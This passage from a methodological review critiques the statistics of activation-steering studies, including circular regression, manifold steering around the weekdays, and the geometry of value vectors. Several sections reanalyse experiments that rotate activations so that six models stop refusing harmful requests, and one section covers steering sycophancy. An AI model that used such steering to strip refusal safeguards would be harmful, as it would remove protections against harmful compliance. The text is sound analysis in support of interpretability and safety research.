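The number of coefficients up to degree L is (L + 1)² for p = 3. For the 3,584 dimensions of Qwen2.5-7B, it is 3,585 at degree one and 6,427,904 at degree two. The experimenter needs to test at least as many directions as there are coefficients. At Vu and Nguyen's speed of about 10 minutes for 36 angles, this would take about 17 hours for degree one and 3.4 years for degree two. Covering the sphere so that every direction lies within 10° of a tested one would take more than 10^2,700 directions.

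Most of those measurements would also show little effect, because a random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.017 with the preferred direction. Even an amplitude of 30 percentage points would then change the success rate by only half a point. Moving every activation fully onto one direction in the full space would also erase the prompt's content from that layer, since the activations there would differ only in norm. A sweep over two angles is practical because the experimenter picks three axes beforehand, but the preferred direction it finds is the best only within their span.

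## Experiments in which the output is also cyclic

Some concepts, such as the days of the week, are cyclic. Steering a model around the week changes its answer from Monday to Tuesday and eventually back to Monday, so the intervention and the outcome are both angles. The analysis then measures how closely the answer follows the steering, rather than where a score peaks.

### Steering around the week

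Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, steered Llama-3.1-8B along a fitted curve instead of a straight line. They call this manifold steering, a manifold being a smooth curve or surface. For weekdays, they fitted the curve as follows:

1. Ask the model 49 questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?", covering every starting day and every gap from one to seven days. Record the last token's activation at layer 28.
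2. Reduce the activations to 64 dimensions with principal component analysis.
3. Average the activations of all questions with the same correct answer, which gives seven centroids, one per day.
4. Compute each centroid's angle from its first two principal components, as atan2(PC2, PC1).
5. Join the centroids in order of angle with a periodic cubic spline, which forms a smooth closed loop.

They fitted a second loop to the model's outputs. Each output is a list of eight probabilities, one for each day of the week and one for all other tokens. Taking the square root of each probability turns the list into a point on a sphere, where the ordinary distance between two points reflects how different their distributions are.

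To steer from one day to another, the researchers replaced the last token's activation with each of 50 points along the loop and averaged the output probabilities over 16 prompts. They then did the same along the straight line between the two centroids for comparison. Manifold steering moved the probability through the days in order, while linear steering made it jump between days that are not adjacent. Goodfire's *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks*, a summary by the interpretability company involved in the work, shows that linear steering also produced tokens that are not days of the week.

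Geometry explains much of this. If the days were evenly spaced on a perfect circle, the straight line from Monday to Thursday would pass the centre at a distance of only 22% of the radius, and activations near the centre do not resemble any particular day. The middle fifth of the line would also span more than half of the angle between the two days, so the answer would change abruptly there.

Wurgaft and colleagues measured how unnatural a path's outputs were by adding up their distances from the output loop. The distance between distributions p and q is −ln Σ √(pⱼqⱼ), which is zero when they are identical. The total averaged 0.34 (standard error 0.03) for manifold steering and 0.93 (0.11) for linear steering. For months of the year, the totals were 0.36 for manifold steering and 1.09 for linear steering.

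The standard errors are too small by a factor of about 1.4, because steering from Monday to Thursday passes through the same points as steering from Thursday to Monday, so the 42 ordered pairs of days contain only 21 different paths. The gap between the two methods is still clear after correcting for this. Manifold steering also replaces only the 64 fitted components, while linear steering replaces the whole activation. This difference should hardly matter for weekdays, since activations from 49 questions vary in at most 48 dimensions, but it could matter for a similar experiment on people's ages, which used 909 questions.

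Wurgaft and colleagues also ran the experiment in reverse, searching for activations that would move the outputs along the output loop. The search started from a straight line, but the resulting paths bent towards the activation loop. The activation loop accounted for 77% of the paths' variation, compared with 42% for a straight line.

These measurements test whether steered outputs look natural. A model could stay on the output loop and still answer with the wrong day, so checking that the answer follows the steering requires regressing the answer's angle on the steering angle.

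### Turning seven probabilities into an angle

Place Monday at 0° and each later day another 360°/7 = 51.4° around the circle. If day j has angle ψⱼ and probability pⱼ, the output vector is

(Σ pⱼ cos ψⱼ, Σ pⱼ sin ψⱼ)

The direction φ of the resultant vector is the circular mean of the answer. Its length M is 1 if the model puts all its probability on one day, and falls as the probability spreads to other days or to tokens that aren't days.

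An output of 80% Friday, 10% Thursday and 10% Saturday has φ = 206°, which is Friday, and M = 0.92. An output split evenly between Monday and Thursday has φ = 77°, which is between Tuesday and Wednesday, although the model would never answer Tuesday or Wednesday. The low M of 0.22 indicates that φ alone is misleading here. A plot of all eight probabilities shows the split between Monday and Thursday.

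The model computes these probabilities in a single pass, so sampling answers is unnecessary. If only sampled answers are available, each one counts as a vector of length one.

### Regression from one circle to another

The basic circular-circular regression model is

φᵢ = α + wθᵢ + εᵢ (mod 360°)

where θᵢ is the steering angle, φᵢ the output angle, α a constant offset and εᵢ an error. The winding number w is how many times the answer goes around its circle while the steering goes around once. It has to be a whole number because a full turn of steering returns the model to where it began. At w = −1 the answer moves backwards through the week, and at w = 0 steering has no systematic effect on it.

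Ordinary least squares ignores the wrap at 360°. *Regression Models for Directional Data Based on Nonnegative Trigonometric Sums* (2023) credits Lund with proposing in 1999 to minimise a circular distance instead. The usual choice, also used in *Nonparametric tests for circular regression*, is

1 − cos(observed angle − predicted angle)

which is 0 for a perfect prediction and 2 for one on the opposite side. Fitting the model then takes three steps:

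1. For each candidate w, compute the residual angles rᵢ = φᵢ − wθᵢ.
2. Average the vectors Mᵢ(cos rᵢ, sin rᵢ). The direction of the average is the best offset α for that w, and its length is ρ_w.
3. Choose the w with the largest ρ_w.

This works because the expected error of an answer drawn from the model's probabilities is 1 − Mᵢ cos(rᵢ − α), if a token that is not a weekday counts as an error of 1. The smallest possible average error over the sweep is 1 − ρ_w. Uncertain outputs get less weight.

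*Model-based clustering using a new mixture of circular regressions* (2026) notes that a 1969 model with an unrestricted slope has infinitely many equally good fits. Even if the slope is restricted to whole numbers, a sweep of seven evenly spaced angles can only distinguish winding numbers from −3 to 3 because of aliasing.

Days may also be unevenly spaced around the loop. *Two-stage Circular-circular Regression with Zero-inflation* (2019) describes two more flexible models. The first fits the cosine and sine of the output angle separately, each with several harmonics of the input angle. The second uses a Möbius transformation, as the *CircaFMM* curve does, so the output angle still goes around once but moves faster in some places than in others.

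With several prompts, each prompt's average residual vector is one observation, and the T² test described earlier can check whether the prompts share an offset. In a rotate-by experiment, φ should be the change from the unsteered answer, because the unsteered answer is a different day for different prompts.

### A seven-day example

Suppose an experimenter steers the day mentioned in the question "What day is three days after this one?" The answer should always be three days after the steered day. The model gets six of the seven right and is one day late for Sunday:

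| Steered day | Number | Answer | Number | Days later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 0 | Thursday | 3 | 3 |
| Tuesday | 1 | Friday | 4 | 3 |
| Wednesday | 2 | Saturday | 5 | 3 |
| Thursday | 3 | Sunday | 6 | 3 |
| Friday | 4 | Monday | 0 | 3 |
| Saturday | 5 | Tuesday | 1 | 3 |
| Sunday | 6 | Thursday | 3 | 4 |

The ordinary correlation between the two columns of numbers is −0.40, which suggests that later days produce earlier answers. Without the mistake, it would be −0.50. When every answer follows a rule with an offset of k days, the correlation is 1 − k(7 − k)/8, so it depends only on the offset and equals 1, 0.25, −0.25 or −0.50.

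The regression recovers the rule easily. With w = 1, six residuals are 154° and one is 206°, so ρ₁ = 0.95 and the offset is 161°, or 3.1 days. For every other winding number from −3 to 3, ρ is 0.12.

### Correlation between two angles

Chakraborty and Wong (2018), in *On the circular correlation coefficients for bivariate von Mises distributions*, give the formulas for two common circular correlations. The Fisher–Lee coefficient compares every pair of observations:

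r = Σ sin(θᵢ − θⱼ) sin(φᵢ − φⱼ) / √(Σ sin²(θᵢ − θⱼ) · Σ sin²(φᵢ − φⱼ))

It is 1 for a perfect rule with w = 1 and −1 for a perfect rule with w = −1, regardless of the offset. In the example, it is 0.92.

The Jammalamadaka–Sarma coefficient measures each steering angle from the mean direction of the steering angles, and each output angle from the mean direction of the output angles. It is unsuitable for a full, even sweep because the steering angles then have no mean direction. If software computes an arbitrary one from rounding error, the coefficient can fall anywhere between −1 and 1, even when the output angle follows the steering angle exactly.

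If all the output vectors have length one, some algebra links the Fisher–Lee coefficient to the regression:

r = (ρ₁² − ρ₋₁²) / √((1 − D_θ²)(1 − D_φ²))

where D_θ and D_φ are the mean resultant lengths of the doubled steering and output angles. The coefficient therefore depends on winding numbers 1 and −1 and misses the others. *The Thousand-Pulsar-Array programme on MeerKAT XVII* (2025), which applies it to radio signals from a rotating star, points out that it is zero for the perfect rule φ = 2θ.

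Majumdar (2026), in *A Circular Chatterjee's Correlation Coefficient*, offers an alternative based on ranks. Sort the n observations by input angle, and let dₖ be the number of ranks the output moves around its circle between one observation and the next. The coefficient is

ξ = 1 − 6 Σ dₖ(n − dₖ) / (n²(n + 1))

The statistic is near zero when the angles are independent, and in large samples it approaches 1 when the input determines the output. In simulations of φ = 2θ with 200 observations, it averaged 0.94, while the Fisher–Lee correlation averaged 0.005.

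The rank method needs closely spaced inputs. With only the seven days as inputs, the same doubling rule gives ξ = −0.07 because neighbouring inputs no longer have neighbouring outputs, whereas the regression still gives ρ₂ = 1. Majumdar also warns that the formula for ξ assumes no ties, so it doesn't suit outputs recorded only as one of seven days.

### Testing circular order

Some experiments test whether a set of items lies around a circle in a predicted order. Ignoring direction, seven items have 6!/2 = 360 circular orders, so if all orders were equally likely, seven centroids would follow the calendar with probability 1/360. Wurgaft and colleagues found a loop in calendar order, so p ≈ 0.003 before any steering.

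Psychologists use a randomisation test when the data are similarities between items. A circular order predicts that neighbours are more similar than items two steps apart, which are more similar than items three steps apart, and so on. For seven items this gives 147 predictions, each comparing two pairs of items. The correspondence index is the share of predictions that hold minus the share that fail. The test recomputes the index after shuffling the item labels and counts how often a shuffled order scores at least as high as the original.

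*Development and Validation of a Circumplex Measure of the Interpersonal Culture* tested eight questionnaire scales about workplaces. Of 288 predictions, 283 held, which gave an index of 0.97 and p < 0.0005. A high index is weaker evidence when there are fewer items. *Multi-Agent LLMs for Occupational Profiling* used language models to rate occupations on six types of vocational interest. Its index was 0.65, but its p-value was 0.136 because six items have only 60 circular orders, and about eight of them fitted at least as well as the predicted one.

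The Mantel test uses the sizes of the similarities as well as their order. *Dismantling the Mantel tests* (2011) describes the procedure. The analyst compares the observed matrix with the theoretical one, then repeats the comparison many times, each time shuffling the item labels of one matrix so that its rows and columns move together. Shuffling individual entries would be wrong because each item contributes to many pairs. *Trait-relevant movies amplify neuroticism-associated brain responses* gives this reason for shuffling participants' labels, which it does 10,000 times.

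### Human values in steering space

*Steering Geometry* (September 2026) compares steering directions with Shalom Schwartz's psychological theory of human values. The theory arranges values in a circle, with compatible ones such as benevolence and universalism close together and conflicting ones such as self-direction and conformity far apart. The study used 20 values, spaced 18° apart.

For each value, the researchers sampled 200 questions, each with one answer that expressed the value and one that didn't. They built 20 steering vectors with each of seven methods, subtracted the average vector, and computed the cosine similarity of every pair. They then correlated the 190 similarities with the cosines of the angles between the values in the theory. The rank correlations were:

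| Source of the vectors | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means, in a sparse feature space | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Difference in means | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Spherical steering | 0.40 | 0.49 |
| ODESteer, which moves activations along a curved path | 0.27 | 0.31 |
| Unsteered activations | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| Three methods that optimise the model's answers | 0.03 to 0.12 | −0.05 to 0.11 |

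The p-values, as low as 10⁻¹³, come from standard tests that wrongly treat the 190 pairs as independent. A Mantel test, which shuffles the labels, is more appropriate, and its p-value can be bounded from the published numbers. Because every row of the theoretical matrix has the same sum, shuffling gives a Pearson correlation with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of at most 0.077. The highest Pearson correlation on Qwen was 0.506, or 6.6 standard deviations. By Cantelli's inequality, which holds for any distribution, the one-sided p-value is at most about 0.02. The real value is probably much smaller, so the association is unlikely to be chance.

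The evidence that the vectors form a circle is less certain. Suppose the 20 values formed four clusters of five neighbours, with equal similarity inside every cluster and equal similarity between all clusters. The clusters would have no circular order, but the correlation with the theory would still be 0.62, higher than any in the study. The results therefore show that neighbouring values tend to have similar vectors, which both a circle and a set of clusters would explain. A better test would use only pairs at least five steps apart and check whether similarity keeps falling up to ten steps, which it would not do if the vectors formed these clusters.

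The similarity between neighbours may also come partly from the data. Most examples come from 9,324 arguments, which yielded 25,517 examples because annotators often assigned several values to one argument. If they tended to assign neighbouring values together, that alone would make the vectors similar. When the researchers favoured arguments with a single value, which then made up about half the data, the highest correlation on Qwen fell from 0.51 to 0.36. The correlation for unsteered activations also fell, and the researchers attribute part of the change to the different mix of examples. New samples and paraphrased texts changed the results much less.

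The study also steered towards each value and measured the effect on the other 19. Across 14 combinations of method and model, how well these side effects followed the circle correlated with agreement with the theory (rank correlation 0.84). It correlated almost as strongly with the accuracy gain on the target value (0.78), and 14 points are too few to tell which correlation is stronger. The researchers argue that the optimised vectors steer about as well as the others despite their poor geometry. That is roughly true on Qwen, but on Llama those vectors improved accuracy by 6 to 8 percentage points, compared with 18 to 20 for the three methods that agreed best with the theory.

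## How published steering studies analyse their angle sweeps

The table compares how four studies from 2025 and 2026 measured a model's behaviour against a rotation angle.

| | Vu and Nguyen | Dang and Ngo | Chen and colleagues | Nguyen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angles | 0° to 360°, every 10° | 0° to 360°, every 10° | −90° to 150°, every 30° | 0° to 180° from the target; step absent from the main text |
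| Evaluation prompts | 104 for refusal; number for emotion not stated | 104 | Three datasets; sizes not stated | Number absent from the main text |
| Decoding and seeds | Neither stated | Greedy; no seeds stated | Neither stated in the set-up | Both absent from the main text |
| Intervals | Checklist claims error bars; no caption or text describes any | None; the ± values are spreads across angles | None | None in the main results |
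| Choice of best angle | Tuned when comparing methods; no held-out prompts mentioned | Highest score on the evaluation prompts | Largest change from the unsteered model | None chosen; scores averaged over angles |
| Test for peaks | None | None, though the text reports two peaks in some models | None; rank correlation only | None |
| Control plane | Two random directions; also b1 with a random direction | None | None | None in the main text |

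A conclusion reported without an interval can still be right. Whether sampling error could make it wrong depends on the size of the effect and on what the researchers conclude from that effect.

### Refusal in six models

Vu and Nguyen ran angle sweeps on six models with 3 to 14 billion parameters: three from the Qwen2.5 family, two from the Llama 3 family, and Gemma-2-9B. They counted refusals by phrase matching and used two classifiers, Llama Guard 3 and HarmBench, to detect harmful answers. They also used a larger language model, QVQ-72B, to sort answers into four categories: refusals, tactful redirections without harmful content, reluctant answers that eventually comply, and direct answers.

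In all six models, refusal was high on one arc of the circle and low on the opposite arc, and harm scores followed the opposite pattern. The effect was weakest in Gemma-2-9B. In the other five models, refusals were the most common category on the high-refusal arc. As the angle moved away from that arc, redirections became the most common, followed by the two kinds of compliance.

Sampling error cannot explain a swing this large. Vu and Nguyen report exact rates only for a related comparison, in which each activation rotates in the plane containing it and the refusal direction. The unsteered models refused between 79% and 100% of the 104 requests. At the tuned setting, no answer from any model contained a refusal phrase. With 0 refusals in 104 answers, the one-sided 95% upper limit on the true refusal rate is 3%, or 6% after a Bonferroni correction for choosing among 36 angles.

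The amount of harmful compliance is less certain, because the classifiers disagree. Llama Guard 3 rated at least 99% of the tuned answers harmful in every model, while HarmBench rated 63% to 88% harmful, depending on the model. The gap of 13 to 37 points exceeds the sampling margin of at most 9 points, so more prompts would not close it.

The finding that the two arcs lie opposite each other is partly automatic, because the midpoint of any arc is exactly 180° from the midpoint of the rest of the circle. If there are transitions between the high arc and the low one, the distance between their midpoints can differ from 180° by only half the difference between the two transitions' widths. The data still had to show that each model has one high arc rather than several, which requires a test for extra peaks.

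The order of the four categories also needs a test. If two categories have shares p₁ and p₂ at the same angle, their difference has variance (p₁ + p₂ − (p₁ − p₂)²)/N. With shares of 45% and 35% and 104 prompts, the standard error is 8.7 points, so a 10-point lead is barely more than one standard error. Agreement between neighbouring angles adds only some support because those angles share the same prompts. Vu and Nguyen do not report checking QVQ-72B's categories against human labels.

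Vu and Nguyen conclude that rotation performs as well as or better than earlier methods. Rotation had a much larger effect than directional ablation, which removes an activation's component along the steering direction, but the evidence supports only a tie between rotation and addition. Those two methods had identical phrase-match and HarmBench scores in all six models, and their Llama Guard 3 scores differed by 3 answers out of 624. This agrees with Vu and Nguyen's derivation, in which adding a vector and restoring the norm amounts to a rotation.

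### Happiness and anger

Vu and Nguyen give less detail about the emotion sweeps. They do not state which models they steered or how many Alpaca instructions they used. EmoLLaMA-13B rated the intensity of the emotion, with scores near 1 for the strongest.

The happiness score rises until 140°, stays high until 180°, and drops between 290° and 310°. Vu and Nguyen don't describe the score between 180° and 290°, but they label a sample answer at 230° "happy", so it probably stays high until the drop.

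Suppose it rises in a straight line from 0° to 140°, stays level until 290°, and falls in a straight line to 310°. The definitions of the preferred angle then disagree:

| Definition | Preferred angle |
|---|---|
| Highest point | Anywhere from 140° to 290° |
| Midpoint of the plateau | 215° |
| Midpoint of the arc above half height | 185° |
| First-harmonic phase | 188° |

If the plateau ended at 180°, its midpoint would be 160° instead of 215°, so the unreported part of the curve could move the preferred angle by 55°. The high and low arcs are not opposite each other either. The low arc runs from 310° to 0°, so its midpoint is 335°, only 120° from the plateau's midpoint of 215°.

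The anger score starts high, falls between 60° and 120°, and is low from 120° to 180°. But the text also describes it as rising over that same 60° range and again "from 190 to 180", so it is unknown where the low range ends. A table of the 36 averages would have resolved both problems.

Vu and Nguyen interpret the gradual changes as fine-grained control. However, an average can change gradually even if every prompt switches abruptly. If each answer flipped from sad to happy at its own angle, and these angles were spread evenly between 0° and 140°, the average would rise in a straight line. The sample answers are some evidence against abrupt switching. The model sounds melancholic at 50° and content at 100° when asked how it feels, so at least one prompt passes through intermediate moods. Separate curves for each prompt would show whether this is typical.

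### Side effects and random planes

Vu and Nguyen looked for side effects by running six benchmarks of 100 questions each at every angle. Accuracy mostly stayed near the unsteered level, except in Qwen2.5-3B, the smallest Qwen model, where it fell on all six benchmarks between 160° and 280°.

This drop is unlikely to be noise, because the benchmarks use different questions. If each benchmark's weak arc had a random position on the circle, the other five would all fall within 20° of the first in about 1 case in 20,000.

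Vu and Nguyen attribute the drop to a competing feature in the steering plane, but Qwen2.5-3B may instead tolerate rotation badly. It was also the only model whose behaviour changed noticeably in a random plane, where its output was erratic and often incoherent. Running the benchmarks in label-shuffled planes that move the activations equally far would separate the two explanations. Part of the drop in arithmetic also comes from grading. The model often gave the right number in the wrong format, which the strict version of that benchmark marks as an error.

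For the other models, the claim that steering preserves accuracy rests on only 100 questions per benchmark. Suppose steering changes the outcome on 10% of questions, half from wrong to right and half from right to wrong. The difference from the unsteered model then has a standard error of 3.2 points on a single benchmark, so the 95% interval is about ±6 points and includes a 5-point loss. Pooling all six benchmarks narrows the interval to ±2.5 points.

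Vu and Nguyen also remark that steered models often beat the unsteered ones. Under the same assumption, chance alone would produce this at nearly half the angles. If the errors were independent, the model steered at the best of 36 angles would be about 7 points ahead of the unsteered one.

Their evidence on fluency is stronger. They measured how much perplexity changes from one angle to the next, which indicates how sensitive the text is to the exact angle. The average change was 3 to 300 times smaller in the fixed steering plane than in planes built from each activation and the refusal direction. This held in all six models, which would have a 1 in 64 chance of happening if neither type of plane had an advantage. Noise inflates the measure for both types, because measured perplexity varies between angles even when the true curve is flat, but the noise would have to be far greater in one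 type to produce such ratios.

Perplexity also fell below the unsteered level at angles where models stopped refusing. Vu and Nguyen take this to mean that safety training hides harmful content without removing it. Repetitive text has low perplexity too, so testing this conclusion requires a comparison that controls for repetition and length.

Their random-plane control, with two random axes, had little or no effect on refusal in five of the six models. They do not mention more than one random plane per model, which is too few for a useful test within a model, but the six models together are more informative. If steering planes were no better than random ones, the steering plane would have the larger effect in all six models with probability 1/64, or 0.016. If the erratic Qwen2.5-3B is counted against the steering plane, the probability of a larger effect in at least five models is 0.11.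 Both probabilities ignore the size of the effect, which was close to the full range of the score for the steering plane in some models and almost nothing for the random planes.

The more serious weakness is that the control changed the activations only slightly. A random plane contains very little of an activation's length (see the section on the steering plane). With a random first axis, the adaptive version that Vu and Nguyen used here probably also skips about half of the activations. The control therefore shows that small changes within arbitrary planes don't stop refusals, but it doesn't show what a change as large as the one made by steering would do in an unrelated plane.

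A second control kept b1 and replaced b2 with a random direction. Steering became weaker and less smooth in most models, although Qwen2.5-7B remained easy to control. The replacement also changed how much of the activation lies in the plane, so the weaker steering is not clear evidence that b2 itself matters. For example, the activation (3, 4, 12) has an in-plane length of 5 when b1 and b2 are the first two coordinates. If the new second axis is perpendicular to the activation, the in-plane length falls to 3, and rotate-to 180° puts −3 along b1 instead of −5, which by itself would weaken steering. Reporting the average in-plane length for both planes would show how much of the weakening this change explains.

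### The design of Selective Steering

Dang and Ngo compared five steering methods on eight models. They used greedy decoding throughout, so the results are reproducible and sampling error comes mainly from the choice of prompts. Their 104 evaluation prompts come from the same collection of 520 requests that Vu and Nguyen drew from, so agreement between the two studies is little evidence that the results hold for other kinds of request.

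For each method, Dang and Ngo picked the setting with the highest score and reported that score on the same prompts. The resulting selection bias, quantified in an earlier section, favours rotation methods over directional ablation, because a rotation method's reported score is the best of 36, while directional ablation has no angle to tune and so has only one score. The benchmark accuracies in the same study avoid this problem because Dang and Ngo measured them at the chosen angle but did not use them to choose it.

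Two ablation experiments introduce a different bias. One varies the set of steered layers, and the other replaces rotate-by with rotate-to. Both use the single angle at which the researchers' full method scored highest, and they describe this as a way to ensure a fair comparison. It would be fair if every variant peaked at the same angle. Suppose two variants have the success rates

0.5 + 0.4 cos(θ − 200°) and 0.5 + 0.4 cos(θ − 60°)

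They are equally good at their own best angles, where both reach 90%. At 200°, the second scores 19%.

Such shifts are likely, because rotate-by and rotate-to sweeps can peak at different angles and rotate-by edits can accumulate over layers. The ablations compare the variants at one angle. A full sweep of each variant, with its angle chosen on separate prompts, would show which steers best.

The ± values in the table of text quality are standard deviations across steering angles. They describe how much quality varies around the circle and are not margins of error. A cosine with an amplitude of 0.3 has a standard deviation of 0.21 across angles even when measured without error. Using more prompts would shrink a standard error but not this standard deviation.

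Dang and Ngo also report two distinct peaks for the Gemma models and suggest that these models have several refusal-related directions, but they don't test the second peak. It could come from the grading, because they checked their classifiers by hand and warn that one tends to mark degraded text as unsafe. The next step would be to check whether both peaks appear with the graders that don't have this fault, and then to apply the test for extra peaks to those scores.

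Their claim of smooth control has the same problem as the emotion sweeps, but more severely. With greedy decoding and a yes-or-no score, each prompt either succeeds or fails at a given angle, so the success rate can vary smoothly only if different prompts switch between success and failure at different angles.

### A sycophancy sweep that omits 180°

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with the user whether or not the user is right. Chen and colleagues compared their own method, which rescales activations, with four others, including Angular Steering. They gave three models multiple-choice questions together with a user's mistaken opinion and counted honest and sycophantic answers. The questions came from three datasets, which covered claims about language tasks, feedback scenarios and mathematics.

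One study rotated activations at a single layer to nine angles and summarised each sweep by the Spearman correlation between the steering setting and honesty. This correlation is 1 if honesty always rises with the setting and −1 if it always falls. It averaged −0.29 for Angular Steering and +0.92 for the study's own method. The study concluded that there is no consistent relationship between angle and behaviour.

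A rank correlation is unsuitable for this purpose because any cosine with one cycle per turn must switch between rising and falling somewhere in a 240° range. If honesty followed a noise-free cosine with its peak at 30°, the middle of the range, the Spearman correlation would be exactly zero.

Chen and colleagues published the rates at every angle, so readers can fit a curve themselves. These are the percentages of honest answers from Gemma-2-9B:

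| Angle | Task claims | Feedback | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| −90° | 14.6 | 71.6 | 14.3 |
| −60° | 4.9 | 63.8 | 11.4 |
| −30° | 3.7 | 52.6 | 8.6 |
| 0° | 39.0 | 75.0 | 24.3 |
| 30° | 4.9 | 47.4 | 10.0 |
| 60° | 7.3 | 53.4 | 10.0 |
| 90° | 12.2 | 60.3 | 15.7 |
| 120° | 24.4 | 68.1 | 21.4 |
| 150° | 34.1 | 72.4 | 25.7 |
| Unsteered | 39.0 | 75.0 | 24.3 |

The row for 0° is identical to the unsteered model, which shouldn't happen in a rotate-to sweep. It also differs sharply from the rows for −30° and 30°. Rotation was probably not applied at 0°.

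Without that row, a single cosine explains 94% to 97% of the variation between the other eight angles in each dataset, with amplitudes of 17, 16 and 9 percentage points. Judging from the percentages, each dataset has between 70 and 116 questions, so the amplitudes would be 3.5 to 7 standard errors from zero if the responses were independent. Gemma therefore responds consistently to the angle.

The fitted peaks are at 178°, 201° and 177°, all in the part of the circle that the sweep left out. They are expected there because, by construction, the first axis points towards sycophancy, so honesty should be highest at about 180°. If only the first axis matters, the curve is also symmetric about 0°, so opposite settings such as −30° and 30° should give similar results. Chen and colleagues present this similarity as a failure of the method.

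The other two models support the original conclusion better. On the task claims, Llama-3.1-8B's honesty varied between 11.1% and 13.6%, a difference of two answers. On the feedback questions, Qwen2.5-7B's rates ranged from 49% to 61%. That 12-point span is smaller than the 14 points that nine independent samples of 116 answers would typically span if the angle had no effect.

The overall ranking of the methods would probably stay the same too. At their peaks, Gemma's fitted curves reach 33%, 81% and 25%, so the largest gain over the unsteered model is about 6 points, on feedback. Including that gain would raise Angular Steering's average best gain in honesty from 2.2 to about 3 points, still far below the 13.5 points of the researchers' own method. The researchers also had fewer settings to choose from for their own method than for Angular Steering, so picking the largest change did not unfairly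 favour it.

### Comparing methods at the same angle

Nguyen and colleagues compared their method, COAST, with rotation along the shortest arc. Both methods bring an activation to a chosen angle from the target direction and differ only in where they place it on that latitude, so comparing them at equal angles holds steering strength fixed. Comparing methods at equal parameter values often fails to do this. For addition and Angular Steering, whose parameters have other meanings, they plotted benchmark accuracy against steering success rate, which shows which method loses less accuracy at the same success rate.

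For the comparison with the shortest arc, they also averaged each score over angles from 0° to 180° instead of picking a best angle. This removes selection bias but dilutes any real difference, because the two methods coincide at 0° and 180°. The radius of the latitude is proportional to sin θ, so the latitude shrinks to a point at those angles. The methods have the most room to differ at 90°.

COAST had the higher average success rate in three of the four models, with differences of +0.5, +2.1, −0.7 and +0.2 percentage points. If the methods were equally good, COAST would still lead in at least three of four models by chance 5 times in 16. If the difference between the methods varies from prompt to prompt with a standard deviation of 10 points, a 2.1-point gap would reach 1.96 standard errors with about 90 prompts, and a 0.5-point gap with about 1,500. With the usual number of prompts, only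 the 2.1-point difference, on Llama-3.2-3B, is large enough to plausibly be a real effect, and it still needs a confidence interval.

### Large effects and the cost of more runs

The effects are large enough to justify omitting confidence intervals for the overall change in refusal and for the edges of a steep arc. If a success rate climbs from 0% to 100% over 30°, it changes by 3.3 points per degree. With 104 prompts, the angle where it crosses 50% then has a margin of about ±3°, which is less than the grid spacing. But if the climb takes 140°, as in the happiness sweep, a yes-or-no score would locate the crossing only to within about ±14°.

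The defence fails where the conclusion rests on a small difference, as it does for the comparison of rotation with addition, most of the gaps between COAST and the shortest arc, and small changes in benchmark accuracy. It also fails for second peaks, whose height above the nearest dip may be a small part of the total swing. A large effect also does not show that the preferred angle would be the same in a plane built from other texts. Neither Vu and Nguyen nor Dang and Ngo report a sweep in a plane rebuilt from a fresh sample.

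Compute time is a weaker defence for omitting these analyses. Resampling the prompts uses saved scores, so it requires no new text. For new sweeps, grading with the phrase match and the two classifiers took Vu and Nguyen about 10 minutes on one GPU, as long as generating the answers. The control with 19 label-shuffled planes would therefore take about 85 minutes per model, plus the time to build the planes, compared with four hours per model for their benchmark runs. Only the four-category grading takes a lot of compute to repeat, at 50 minutes on four GPUs.

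Holding out prompts for testing also adds little error to the refusal direction. Vu and Nguyen used 416 requests from the collection to build the direction and 104 to evaluate it. Moving 104 of the 416 to a separate test set would leave 312 for the direction. In the earlier example, this would increase the error from 18° to about 20°.

Most of the practices that a better analysis needs already appear in published studies. Two studies, one by Vu and Nguyen and one by Dang and Ngo, built the direction from one set of prompts and tested it on another, and both plotted the whole circle alongside the unsteered model. In their study of sensitive sectors, Gao and colleagues repeated the procedure with random directions. Aparin and Gaintseva compared angle and norm on two folds of the data. Chen and colleagues reported every rate, which made it possible to find a peak missing from their summary.
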